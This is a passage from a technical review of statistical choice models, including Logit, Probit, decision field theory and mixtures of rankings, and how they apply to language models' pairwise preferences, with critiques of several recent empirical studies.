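The paper calls independence the weakest condition, although the average score is lower for reflexivity (0.17) than for independence (0.55). Independence matters most for Logit, because the formula implies it. A score of 0.92 means the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2, and a score of 0.12 means a factor of about 15. Failing independence is a serious problem for using pairwise utilities to predict choices from longer lists, but it does not refute Logit as a description of forced choices, because those always involve two options.

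The triple restriction is the relevant test for forced choices, but it is not one of the six conditions. The transitivity score checks only which option wins each pair, so choice probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.51 would pass. Buchanan and Foster use the triple restriction elsewhere, as a penalty when they train a language model to have a chosen attitude to risk.

In another test, which compares many prompts, the utility of a portfolio is assumed to be μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. The gap between two scores should then be a constant, κ, times the difference in utility. For seven open-weight language models, κ and β explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the gaps over 680 pairs of portfolios. All 12 language models were risk averse, with β between 0.003 and 0.011.

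An algorithm had selected the 680 pairs to make the estimates precise, which favors large differences in return and risk. When Buchanan and Foster drew pairs at random from the same grid, the two numbers explained only 48% to 71% of the variation. Some of this drop occurs because random pairs differ less, which leaves less variation to explain. But the estimates of κ also rose by 7% to 47% for all seven language models, while β changed by at most 12%. If the assumed utility function and Logit were both exactly right, κ would be the same for any selection of pairs. The scores apparently respond less than proportionally to large differences, so either the utility function is wrong or utility differences do not simply add up across pairs.

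To check the method against a known answer, Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow their formula, with β set to 0.0001 in one version and 0.0045 in another. On pairs held out of training, they recovered β values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both estimates are close to the target but slightly outside the margin implied by their standard errors, contrary to what the paper states. The fitted formula explained more than 99% of the variation in each case. The method therefore works on a language model whose choices follow Logit, and the poorer fits for ordinary language models reflect how those models choose.

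## Decision field theory and data on how long a choice takes

Logit and Probit add noise to each option's utility without explaining where the noise comes from, and they do not model the time a choice takes. Decision field theory derives both the noise and the timing from a description of how a person deliberates. Busemeyer and Townsend (1993) proposed it in *Decision Field Theory*, partly to explain why people's choices violate strong stochastic transitivity. In its simplest forms, the theory reduces to a version of Logit or Probit.

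### How a preference builds up

Busemeyer and Diederich (2002), in *Survey of decision field theory*, explain the theory with a choice between health insurance plans that differ in cost and quality. The chooser's attention moves back and forth between these attributes, favoring the cheaper plan when it is on cost and the higher-quality plan when it is on quality. The chooser keeps a running total of these momentary advantages, called the preference state. With two options, this is a single number x, which rises when the comparison favors option A and falls when it favors option B.

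The drift, d, is A's average advantage per unit of time. The variance, s², measures how much the advantage fluctuates as attention moves. With gambles, the chooser attends to each possible event in proportion to its probability. Suppose A pays $10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, while B pays $4 either way. A is ahead by $6 when the chooser thinks about heads and behind by $4 when they think about tails, so d is 1 and s is 5. If B instead pays $9 on heads and loses $1 on tails, A is ahead by $1 in both cases, so d is still 1, but s is 0 and the chooser always picks A. The amount of noise therefore depends on how the two options compare, not only on each option separately.

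Deliberation can end at a threshold or at a deadline. With a threshold, the chooser stops and picks A if x reaches h first, or B if x reaches −h first. A higher threshold makes choices slower and more consistent. With a deadline, the chooser picks A if x is above zero at time T and B if it is below.

### Deriving Probit and Logit

Assume that x starts at zero and that the chooser forgets nothing. Over any period t, x then changes by a normally distributed amount with mean dt and variance s²t. At a deadline T, x has mean dT and standard deviation s√T, so the probability that it is above zero is

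P(A,B) = Φ(d√T / s).

This is Probit, with a utility difference that grows with the square root of the time allowed.

The threshold case takes one more step. Consider the quantity e^(−cx), where c = 2d/s². For a normally distributed change in x, the average of e^(−c × change) is e^(−cdt + c²s²t/2), and this value of c makes the exponent zero. The average of e^(−cx) therefore never moves from its starting value, which is 1. When deliberation ends, x equals h with probability P and −h with probability 1 − P, so

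P × e^(−ch) + (1 − P) × e^(ch) = 1.

Solving for P gives

P(A,B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2dh/s²)).

This is Logit, with log-odds of 2dh/s². Ordinary Logit uses the same scale to convert utility differences into log-odds for every pair, but here the scale is 2h/s², which varies between pairs because s² does. Doubling the threshold h doubles the log-odds, and so does halving the temperature at which a language model picks its answer. Choices alone therefore cannot show whether a chooser is more careful or less random.

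### One utility scale that violates strong stochastic transitivity

Suppose the drift is 0.2 for A against B, 0.2 for B against C, and 0.4 for A against C, so the drifts fit one utility scale. Let the variances be 0.25, 0.25 and 0.81 respectively, and let the threshold be 1.5 for every pair. The log-odds for A over B are 2 × 0.2 × 1.5 / 0.25 = 2.4, a probability of 0.92. For A over C they are 2 × 0.4 × 1.5 / 0.81 = 1.48, a probability of 0.81. A's drift against C is twice its drift against B, but A beats C less often. An ordinary logit model would add the log-odds for A over B and B over C and predict a probability of 0.99 for A over C.

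Options with fixed attributes can produce these variances. Suppose A's momentary advantage over B is 0.7 half the time and −0.3 the other half, and the same is true of B's advantage over C. Each then has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.25. If the two advantages take the same value 81% of the time, A's advantage over C has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.81.

The violation also depends on the stopping rule. Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and González-Vallejo (2009), in *Cognitive Models of Choice*, assume that people set a threshold proportional to the noise s, which makes the log-odds proportional to d/s instead of d/s².

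| Pair | Drift | Variance | Threshold of 1.5 for every pair | Threshold of 3s | Deadline at time 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| B over C | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| A over C | 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Only the fixed threshold violates strong stochastic transitivity here, but the other two rules can also violate it when the variances differ more. In Busemeyer and Diederich's example, A and B are so similar that comparing them is much less noisy than comparing either with C. With drifts of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, standard deviations of 0.25, 0.9 and 0.9 and a deadline at time 4, the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and A over C are 0.95, 0.67 and 0.81.

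Moderate stochastic transitivity always holds under a deadline. The standard deviation for A against C cannot exceed the sum of the other two standard deviations, so d/s for that pair cannot fall below the smaller of the other two ratios. The fixed threshold breaks even this condition, and it also breaks the random utility condition, because 0.917 + 0.917 − 0.815 is 1.019, which exceeds the limit of 1. No mixture of rankings could produce these choices, and neither could the Probit model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which gives each outcome its own noise variance.

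Busemeyer and Diederich state that the theory satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, because the sign of the drift determines which option is chosen more often, and the drift for A over C is the sum of the drifts for A over B and B over C. A clear cycle in a language model's majority choices would therefore count against this version of the theory as well as against Logit.

When a choice probability is near 0.5, choice times distinguish a small utility difference from a noisy comparison. If the choice ends when x reaches a threshold, the average final value of x equals the drift multiplied by the average time. For A against B, the average final value is 1.5 × (0.917 − 0.083) = 1.25, so the average time is 1.25 / 0.2, or about 6.3 units. For A against C, it is about 2.4 units. The chooser is faster and less consistent on A against C. If both pairs had the same variance, the less consistent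 choice would be slower.

### What changes with longer deliberation

Both formulas imply that a chooser with unlimited time always picks the better option. Busemeyer and Townsend (1992) point out in *Fundamental derivations from decision field theory* that people's choice probabilities instead level off below 1 as they get more time. The full theory therefore includes decay, which pulls x back toward zero at a rate g, so a comparison made u units of time ago has a weight of e^(−gu). With a drift of 0.2, a variance of 0.25 and a decay rate of 0.5, P(A,B) is 0.65 at time 1 with or without decay. By time 12 it is 0.92 without decay, while with decay it has leveled off at 0.79.

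Roger Ratcliff's drift-diffusion model, widely used in psychology, has no decay. It explains the same ceiling by letting the drift vary between trials, so that in some trials the evidence moves firmly toward the worse option. Similarly, a language model's reasoning may lead firmly to A in some trials and to B in others.

Choices can also reverse when the chooser has more time. Busemeyer and Diederich describe a version of the theory in which attention starts on the most important attribute and then moves to the others. If attention starts on cost, which slightly favors A, and then moves to quality, which strongly favors B, a hurried chooser mostly picks A and a patient one mostly picks B. So a difference between a language model's immediate answers and its answers after reasoning would not show that it has two sets of preferences.

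To explain neutral answers, Busemeyer and Townsend's 1992 version of the theory gives the chooser a small probability of declaring indifference each time x passes through zero. Neutral answers are then most common on close pairs, where x stays near zero longer. The process starts over each time x returns to zero, so the ratio of A choices to B choices is the same whether or not the chooser can declare indifference. If this account is right, researchers who drop neutral answers from a language model's tally would recover the forced-choice probability.

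Scheibehenne and colleagues compared how well decision field theory and a rival model predict people's choices. In the rival model, people weigh proportional differences between options, such as one prize being 20% larger. Both models fitted equally well in a first experiment with randomly generated gambles. The researchers then generated new gambles on which the fitted models disagreed as much as possible, and people's choices were much closer to the predictions of decision field theory.

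### When response times reveal a preference

Data on time can also solve a problem with the majority rule, which is that skewed noise can give the majority to the option with the lower average utility. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that a choice is faster when the difference in utility in that trial is larger. They need no formula for this relationship, only that larger differences never produce slower choices. Let F_A(t) be the share of A choices that the chooser has made by time t, and let F_B(t) be the same share for B. The theorem is that A has at least as high an average utility as B, whatever the shape of the noise, if

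P(A,B) × F_A(t) ≥ P(B,A) × F_B(t) for every time t.

By any given moment, A must have been chosen at least as many times as the other option. If A is also ahead at some moment, its average utility is strictly higher.

To see why, let D be the utility of A minus the utility of B in a trial. Choices made by time t are those in which D is above some value v or below −v, so the condition means that D is above v at least as often as it is below −v, for every v. The average of D is the sum, over all v, of the probability that D is above v minus the probability that it is below −v, so it cannot be negative. A majority for A shows only that D is above 0 at least as often as it is below 0, and a few very large advantages for B could still make the average negative. The condition rules this out because those advantages would have produced fast choices of B.

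The earlier chooser with a fluctuating attitude to risk picks a certain unit of money over a gamble 60% of the time, even though the gamble has the higher average utility. The gamble's advantage exceeds 0.83 units of utility in about 20% of trials, while the certain option's advantage never does. The fastest fifth of choices therefore all go to the gamble, but the certain option leads in the full count. Because neither option leads throughout, the theorem does not determine which one is preferred, and the majority rule would pick the wrong one. On the other utility scale, where the prize of 20 always has a utility of 1, the fastest choices would go to the certain option, which would lead from start to finish. Response times could show which scale governs the choices, as long as the utility difference does control speed.

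The condition always holds under the usual assumptions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that data from Logit, Probit or any other model with symmetric noise meet it when larger utility differences produce faster choices. Data from drift-diffusion models with constant or shrinking thresholds also meet it.

The condition may give no result when the noise is not symmetric, as with the chooser whose attitude to risk fluctuates. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also assumed symmetric noise to predict choices that people had not yet made. Suppose people have compared both A and B with a reference option R, and prefer both to R. With symmetric noise, A's advantage over R exceeds its average in half of all trials, so the time by which people have chosen A in half of all trials corresponds to that average advantage. If this time is shorter for A than for B, A has the higher utility, even if nobody has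 compared A with B.

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, report that this method correctly predicted 81% of new choices in an experiment with snacks. They then applied it to two sets of choices between gambles, where it predicted 76% and 72% correctly. The standard methods, which assume particular formulas for utility and noise, predicted at most 60% and 59%. The advantage disappeared when they used response times to predict exact choice frequencies, which requires the stronger assumption that noise has the same distribution for every pair.

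The weak point in using response times to measure preferences is the assumption that faster choices reflect stronger preferences. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) lists several ways it can fail. Some questions are easy for other reasons. For example, people choose quickly and consistently between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus one dollar, although the difference in value is tiny. People may also answer some questions by instinct and others by careful comparison. If they can see how complex a problem is before starting, response times may even rise and then fall as the preference gets stronger.

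### What could stand in for time in a language model

A language model that answers with a single token has no response time in this sense. For prompts of a given length, it performs the same amount of computation whether the options are nearly equal or very different, and the delay a user sees depends mostly on the hardware. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) mentions a possible substitute, the gap between the log-probabilities of the two leading answers, which is larger on logic questions that people answer quickly. In a forced choice, however, that gap is the log-odds of the choice, so it cannot supply the independent information that the theorem requires.

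The length of written reasoning is a better candidate because it varies between repeats of the same question. The same paper cites experiments by de Varda and colleagues in which the length of language models' reasoning correlated with people's average response times on seven kinds of task (correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.89). It adds that researchers disagree about what these correlations mean. *LSPO* (2025), which describes a training method that uses response length, cites findings that incorrect answers follow longer reasoning on average, just as people's errors are often slower than their correct answers. But these tasks have right answers, and the findings may not apply to preferences, because a language model that reasons longer about hard syllogisms might also write at length about an easy choice between two holidays.

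Reasoning length also depends on how much there is to discuss. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven language models a series of letters, one per conversational turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. They varied the number of letters from 20 to 60 and, separately, how lopsided the counts were. Reasoning grew markedly with the number of letters and shrank only weakly as the difference became easier to see. Similarly, a pair of outcomes with long descriptions could produce long reasoning even when the preference is strong. This is a serious problem for methods that compare different pairs, such as the one with the reference option R. It matters less for the basic theorem, which needs only repeats of one pair, so the material stays the same.

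Much of the reasoning may also come after the decision. In decision field theory, deliberation ends when x reaches the threshold, whereas a language model can settle on an answer and then go on checking it. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that when the conversation included a long unrelated text, the reasoning before the first candidate answer shrank by 12.4% and the reasoning after it by 36.1%. Total length would make the decision look much faster, although most of what disappeared was checking. The position of the first candidate answer is therefore a better measure of decision time. A researcher could also cut the reasoning at successive points and ask for an answer at each, as in the work on the belief-action gap, to find where the favored option stops changing.

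Even this measure needs a check that neither option is quicker to argue for. Suppose a language model picks A in 14 of 20 trials, and its six choices of B all follow very short reasoning. Because B leads among the early choices, the theorem would not support a conclusion about which option the model prefers. That is appropriate if short reasoning means a strong advantage for B. But the reasoning might be short only because the case for B takes one sentence to state, while the case for A takes five.

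A researcher can also impose a deadline by limiting the number of reasoning tokens. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) did this with versions of a language model fine-tuned on data with different shares of harmful examples. The version trained without harmful examples gave aligned answers to questions about self-interest 84% of the time with no reasoning and 97% of the time with up to 4,096 reasoning tokens. The rate for a version whose fine-tuning data were 75% harmful was 21 points lower than that version's with no reasoning, 5 points lower with up to 256 tokens, and 4 points lower with up to 4,096.

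The 84% rate conflicts with the simple deadline formula, which gives 50% when T is zero. The preference state is evidently already nonzero when reasoning begins, because the language model has processed the question. The small change after 256 tokens is only weak evidence for decay. Decay would produce a ceiling like this, but rates this close to 100% leave little room for further change. These figures also average over many questions, while the formulas describe one pair at a time.

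Researchers can vary the instructions instead of the token limit. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) asked each question under five conditions: an immediate one-line answer, about three, seven or fifteen steps of reasoning, and no limit. Removing the limit did not reliably produce longer reasoning than asking for fifteen steps, so an experimenter should record the actual length. Researchers could use this design with pairs of outcomes to measure how choice probability changes with deliberation. The reasoning effort setting that many current language models offer is closer to a threshold than a deadline, because the model can still write more about some pairs than others.

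### How language models accumulate evidence

Xue and colleagues also measured how much each letter influenced the final answer. The correct method weights every letter equally. When the language models answered directly, the last few letters counted far more than those in the middle, and performance was close to guessing in most conditions. This resembles decay, although decay would not produce the small extra influence that the first letter also had. After written reasoning, the weights were nearly uniform. In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, the language models went back over the letters and wrote down running counts, which they used in the final answer. The language models thus seem to accumulate evidence through written reasoning, which they do badly when answering directly. The researchers caution that the weights describe how the input relates to the answer and do not show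 that the language model contains an accumulator.

The language models played ten games in one conversation and learned after each whether they had been right. When they answered directly, they became more confident over the ten games, relied more heavily on recent letters and performed worse. A choice probability that moves away from 0.5 over a long conversation may therefore reflect growing confidence without better use of the evidence.

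Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, came closer to fitting decision field theory. Participants pressed four buttons that each showed red or green. One button showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and after 2 to 15 presses the participant had to name the unusual one. People succeeded in about 61% of games, against 67.8% for the best possible strategy. The researchers fitted a choice model in which evidence that is k rounds old has a weight of e^(−βk). A positive β gives older evidence less weight, just as decay does in decision field theory, while a negative β gives it more. A Logit formula then converts the accumulated evidence into a final choice, so the game's length works as a deadline.

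Extended reasoning moved the fitted values for language models toward those for people and mainly improved their use of evidence they already had. The button that GPT-5 named after 15 rounds had an average probability of being correct, given what GPT-5 had seen, of 52% without extended reasoning and 80% with it. The internal activity of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, also tracked the accumulated evidence that the fitted choice model predicted. However, these questions have correct answers and the evidence comes from outside the language model, whereas a language model choosing between two outcomes has to generate the considerations itself.

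No published study appears to have fitted decision field theory or a drift-diffusion model directly to a language model's preferences. A fit to choices alone would be weak evidence, because decision field theory can reproduce any choice probabilities, including cycles, if each pair has its own drift and variance. Busemeyer and Townsend's test for people avoids this problem by fitting choice probabilities and response times together. For language models, the best starting point would be gambles that depend on shared events, because their payoffs and odds fix the drift and variance in advance, up to assumptions about utility and attention. A researcher could choose pairs of gambles with equal average advantages but very different variances, vary the reasoning budget, and check whether the choice probabilities change as the formulas predict.

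## Evidence that one language model follows several rankings

Logit, Probit and decision field theory all describe a chooser with one set of average utilities and some noise around them. A chooser could instead switch between several consistent rankings from answer to answer, which can make its pooled choices look inconsistent. Similarly, voters who each rank the candidates consistently can produce majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A. Chawla and colleagues trace this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writing on church elections. They argue that a language model resembles such an electorate because it learned from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and further training added the judgments of many raters.

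If one language model follows several rankings, two users could get advice based on opposed rankings even though the model's average ranking looks moderate. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fits one set of utilities to each language model and rejects a mixture of several sets as "not conceptually warranted", because the study does not model a population of different decision-makers. But a single language model could still behave like such a population, and its choices can provide evidence about whether it does.

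### Seven language models and four tasks

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight language models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks of 50 items each. Two tasks ask questions with correct answers, namely which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two ask which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice. The people in the last task come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that put such dilemmas to the public, and differ in traits such as age, occupation and whether they are crossing legally.

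The two orders and four wordings described earlier give eight conditions for every pair. The control for labels is weaker because, in the published procedure, the program draws two random letters once per pair and keeps them in all eight conditions. If a language model favors the letter K over Q, it will favor the same item in every trial of a pair with those labels. Chawla and colleagues checked the effects of order and wording on their results but did not run a similar check for labels.

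### What the test of strong stochastic transitivity rules out

The researchers first ranked the 50 items by the average share of comparisons each one won. For every triple in which A ranks above B and B above C, they calculated how far P(A,C) falls below the larger of P(A,B) and P(B,C), counting zero if it does not, and averaged this deficit over all triples. Sampling error alone produces some deficit, so they also fitted a curve in which the choice probability rises with the difference between two items' average win shares, and simulated 1,000 data sets from it.

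The observed deficit was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of language model and task. The difference also stayed significant when the researchers analyzed each of the eight conditions separately. The size of the excess varied widely, with a median across conditions of 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas and 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on the cities. The second figure is statistically significant but too small to matter.

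Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain the choices. This goes too far, because strong stochastic transitivity follows from a single set of utilities only if every option has the same noise. Suppose a language model's utilities for A, B and C are normally distributed with averages of 2, 1 and 0. The standard deviation is 3 for A and 0.1 for the other two. The choice probabilities are then

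P(A,B) = Φ(1 / √9.01) = 0.63, P(B,C) = Φ(1 / √0.02) = 1.00, P(A,C) = Φ(2 / √9.01) = 0.75.

Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A,C) to be at least 1.00, so it fails by 0.25, even though the averages and the majority choices both follow the ranking A, B, C. It fails because the evaluation of A fluctuates so much that A often loses to B and to C, while B almost never loses to C. The Probit choice model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted gives each outcome its own variance, so this violation is not evidence against that model. Chawla and colleagues nevertheless cite the model as an example of the approach they reject.

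One of their results looks like a case of unequal noise. When they fitted several rankings to the choices of DeepSeek-R1 14B, Denver, the 19th largest US city, came third in two of them, nearly level with New York, and 41st in the most heavily weighted one. A language model that is unsure about Denver would produce choices like these. A choice model with unequal variances can represent this uncertainty with one large variance for Denver, whereas a mixture has to add whole new rankings of 50 cities.

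Evidence of cycles would be harder to explain away. Normally distributed noise cannot produce a cycle in the majority choices, whatever the variances, because the option with the higher average utility always wins more than half the time. Independent noise of other shapes can. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of Efron's dice, four dice with unusual numbers on their faces:

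| Die | Faces | Beats |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | B |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | C |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | D |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | A |

Dice can be numbered so that each beats the next with probability 2/3 and the last beats the first. If each option's utility is a roll of its own die, the majority choices form a cycle even though each option's utility distribution stays fixed. Chawla and colleagues describe a cycle in which GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But this is one triple out of 19,600, and their significance tests measure deficits in strong stochastic transitivity, not cycles.

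The control for order is also incomplete. In each of the eight conditions, the item with the lower number in the list either always came first or always came second, so any position effect stayed in the data. Suppose a language model follows Logit with utilities of 2.5, 1.5 and 0 for A, B and C, and adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever option comes first. In one condition, C comes before both A and B, and A comes before B. The log-odds are then 2 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 1.5 for A over C, which give probabilities of 0.88, 0.62 and 0.82. Strong stochastic transitivity fails, although the language model has one ranking and equal noise.

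Averaging the two orders solves this problem if the position effect is the same for every pair, because the averaged probability still rises with the utility difference. However, the averaged data also pool four wordings, which may lead to different rankings. The best control would be to average the orders within each wording, which Chawla and colleagues do not report. Their test is therefore good evidence that neither Logit nor equal-variance Probit fully describes the pooled choices, but it does not show whether the cause of the misfit is unequal noise, labels, wording or a real mixture of rankings.

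### Fitting a mixture of Logits

Any random utility choice model is a mixture of rankings, so the more precise question is whether the utilities of different options fluctuate independently or move together. In the mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted, they move together. Before each answer, the language model draws one of several sets of utilities and then follows Logit with that set. The choice probability is

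P(A,B) = Σ w_k × [α_k / 2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^(−(U_k(A) − U_k(B))))],

where w_k is the probability of drawing set k, U_k contains its utilities and α_k is its lapse rate.

Consistent sets of utilities can still produce a cycle, as in the earlier example with three error-free rankings, but noise within each set weakens the cycle. If three equally likely sets rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, with utilities of 4, 2 and 0 in each ranking and no lapses, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.59.

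The researchers allowed up to five sets and used a prior that favors few sets. They summarize each fit by an effective number of rankings, exp(−Σ w_k ln(w_k)), where w_k is the weight of set k. Two equally likely sets give 2, and weights of 90% and 10% give 1.4. An asterisk marks fits that failed their convergence checks.

| Language model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
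| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

Eight of the 28 fits found a single ranking, and these fits are a problem for the theory. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B violated strong stochastic transitivity by a wide margin, with a median excess of 0.077 across the eight conditions, but the fit found only one ranking, although it allowed up to five. Gemma 4 31B also had a single ranking on three tasks and violated strong stochastic transitivity on all three. Something other than a mixture of rankings must cause these violations, and it may also cause violations where the fit found several rankings.

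The results for the moral dilemmas are the easiest to interpret. Gemma 4 31B had one ranking, which favored saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The human answers, which unsurprisingly varied because they came from many different people, gave three rankings, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The largest resembled Gemma 4's ranking (a correlation of 0.68), while the second favored doctors, executives and people who obeyed the law. Gemma 3 12B had two rankings that matched neither of these patterns, and its overall ranking had a correlation of only 0.06 with Gemma 4's.

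#### How far to trust the number of rankings

Four fits failed the convergence checks, which test whether separate runs of the fitting algorithm arrive at the same answer. A theorem by Makhijani and Ugander helps to explain why such fits are difficult. Fitting is easiest when the log-likelihood is concave, because a concave function has no separate peaks where the algorithm can get stuck. According to the theorem, no model in a broad family of choice models can produce a cycle if its log-likelihood is concave. A model that can represent cycles may therefore have a log-likelihood with several peaks, and the algorithm may settle on the wrong one.

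To test the method, Chawla and colleagues simulated choices from known mixtures of rankings and tried to recover them. With one ranking, recovery was nearly perfect. With five, the fitted utilities kept roughly the right order but not always the right values, the lapse rates came out too low, and the least common rankings were recovered least accurately. Recovery also failed when many rankings were similar or when most answers were random. The researchers state that recovery is faithful for up to four rankings, but they simulated only one, two, three and five.

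This evidence is weakest for the four entries in the table that are above 4. With a cap of five sets, the effective number cannot exceed 5, so 4.89 means the fit used all five about equally. More sets might have fitted better, or the choices might not come from a mixture of rankings. The reported 95% interval of 4.86 to 4.91 does not rule out either possibility, because it assumes the choice model is correct.

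The count can also overstate the number of different rankings. Two sets of utilities may rank the items identically and differ only in how often they predict the higher-ranked item will be chosen. The fit pools wins from all eight conditions, so a separate set could also represent the effect of one wording, such as the instruction to act as a professional comedian.

Another reason for caution is that some of these language models answer without reasoning. When a language model answers with a single token, the random draw picks a token, not a ranking. The fit assigned 4.48 rankings of isotopes to Qwen 2.5 14B, which is not a reasoning model. In such cases the mixture can only summarize the scores, which is compatible with the "as if" reading that Chawla and colleagues adopt. A draw between rankings is more plausible for language models that write new reasoning each time, because the reasoning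 may bring up different considerations.

### Predicting held-out pairs

Five sets of utilities can fit the data better than one simply because they have more free parameters. To check for this, the researchers tested three choice models (plain Logit, Logit with a lapse rate, and the mixture) on pairs held out from fitting. They divided the 1,225 pairs at random into five groups, fitted each model to four groups, and predicted the choice probabilities in the fifth, repeating this until each group had been held out once. They compared the models by the average squared error of these predictions. Each item appears in 49 pairs, so about 39 remain for estimating its utility in each fit.

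The mixture predicted as well as or better than the other two in most cases. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for cities and jokes. They are the study's best evidence that the violations have structure. An effect limited to one pair, such as a preference between its two letters, cannot help predict another pair, so labels alone cannot explain the gains.

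The fits found clearly more than one ranking for five of the seven language models on jokes and for four on cities. These estimates contradict the researchers' explanation for the weak gains on both datasets, which is that the data are "near-unimodal", meaning that one ranking dominates. Elsewhere, the researchers describe the jokes data as multimodal for five language models. If the estimates are right, a mixture can find two or three rankings of jokes without predicting choices much better than a single ranking does, so the number of rankings is a poor guide to how much a language model's preferences vary.

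Chawla and colleagues also did not fit the most relevant alternative, a Probit model with a separate variance for each item. For 50 items, this model has 98 free parameters, compared with 49 for plain Logit and about 250 for the full mixture. It can violate strong stochastic transitivity in the way described above. If it predicted held-out pairs as well as the mixture, unequal noise would be the simpler explanation. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish a mixture from noise that is correlated across items. Correlated noise would need its own choice model.

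### Why pairwise data do not fix the mixture

The earlier examples with three options showed that different mixtures of rankings can produce the same choice probabilities, and more options make the problem worse. Five items have 120 possible rankings but only 10 pairs. Because the weights on the rankings must add up to 1, there are 119 unknown numbers and 10 equations. More trials would make the estimates of the 10 probabilities more precise but would not add equations. According to *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026), Peter Fishburn showed in 1998 that choice data generally do not determine the distribution of preferences.

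Assuming Logit within each set of utilities reduces the number of unknowns. With two sets and five items, there are nine unknowns (four free utilities in each set and one weight) and 10 pair probabilities. With four items, there are seven unknowns and only six probabilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that with five or more items, pair probabilities determine a mixture of two Logits in all but a negligible set of cases, apart from the arbitrary numbering of the two sets.

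Some mixtures of utilities cannot be identified from pair probabilities alone. Suppose a language model uses two sets of utilities equally often. Under the first, it picks either A or B over C 90% of the time, and under the second, it picks C over either of them 90% of the time. Under both, it is indifferent between A and B. Every pair probability is then 0.50. Every pair probability is also 0.50 if one set ranks the options A, C, B and the other B, C, A, and the model picks the higher of two neighboring options 90% of the time. A language model that answers at random would produce the same numbers. Zhang and colleagues regard such cases as special enough to ignore in practice, but identifying a mixture close to one of them would take a very large number of trials.

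Their proof covers two sets of utilities without lapse rates, but Chawla and colleagues fitted up to five sets, each with a lapse rate. The 1,225 pair probabilities outnumber the roughly 250 free parameters, but this does not guarantee a unique solution. The simulations are the only evidence that the fits can recover the truth, so their weak results at five rankings are a reason for caution about the five-ranking fits.

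Several answers from the same draw of utilities would help. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) proves that, for one family of preferences over gambles with three prizes, the joint pattern of answers to three pairwise questions determines the distribution of preferences. Asking a language model each question in a separate call does not give these joint patterns.

### Why most moral choices did not fit a mixture

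Only 13 of the 60 choice sets that Wasson and colleagues collected on moral violations fitted any mixture of strict rankings. The mixture of Logits cannot produce the other 47 exactly, however many sets of utilities it contains, because each Logit is itself a mixture of rankings, and answering at random is equivalent to following a ranking half the time and its reverse the other half. The two results would contradict each other if they held for the same language models and questions.

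The two studies differ in several ways, and pooling is probably the most important. Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately, while Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to the total from two orders and four wordings. A mixture can fit the pooled data even when it does not fit the separate sets, as happened for Gemini in the moral study.

Lapses have a similar effect. Suppose P(A,B) and P(B,C) are 0.95 and P(A,C) is 0.70 when the language model does not lapse. The sum in the triangle inequality is 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.70 = 1.20, which exceeds the limit of 1, so no mixture of rankings fits. If the language model answers at random in 30% of trials, the probabilities become 0.815, 0.815 and 0.64. The sum falls to 0.99, and a mixture fits. Lapses could therefore have hidden violations in Chawla and colleagues' data. They cannot explain the failures in the moral study, because adding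 random answers to a mixture of rankings always produces another mixture of rankings.

The tasks also differ. The people in the Moral Machine dilemmas vary along a few dimensions, so a single principle such as protecting the vulnerable can rank them all. It is harder to see what principle would rank cheating in a card game against eating pizza off a corpse. The measurements also differ in precision. Wasson and colleagues read exact first-token probabilities, so a set could fail by an amount too small for repeated sampling to detect. A fitted mixture can predict well despite such failures. Checking the triangle inequalities in Chawla and colleagues' data, with an allowance for sampling error, would show whether a mixture of rankings is possible there.

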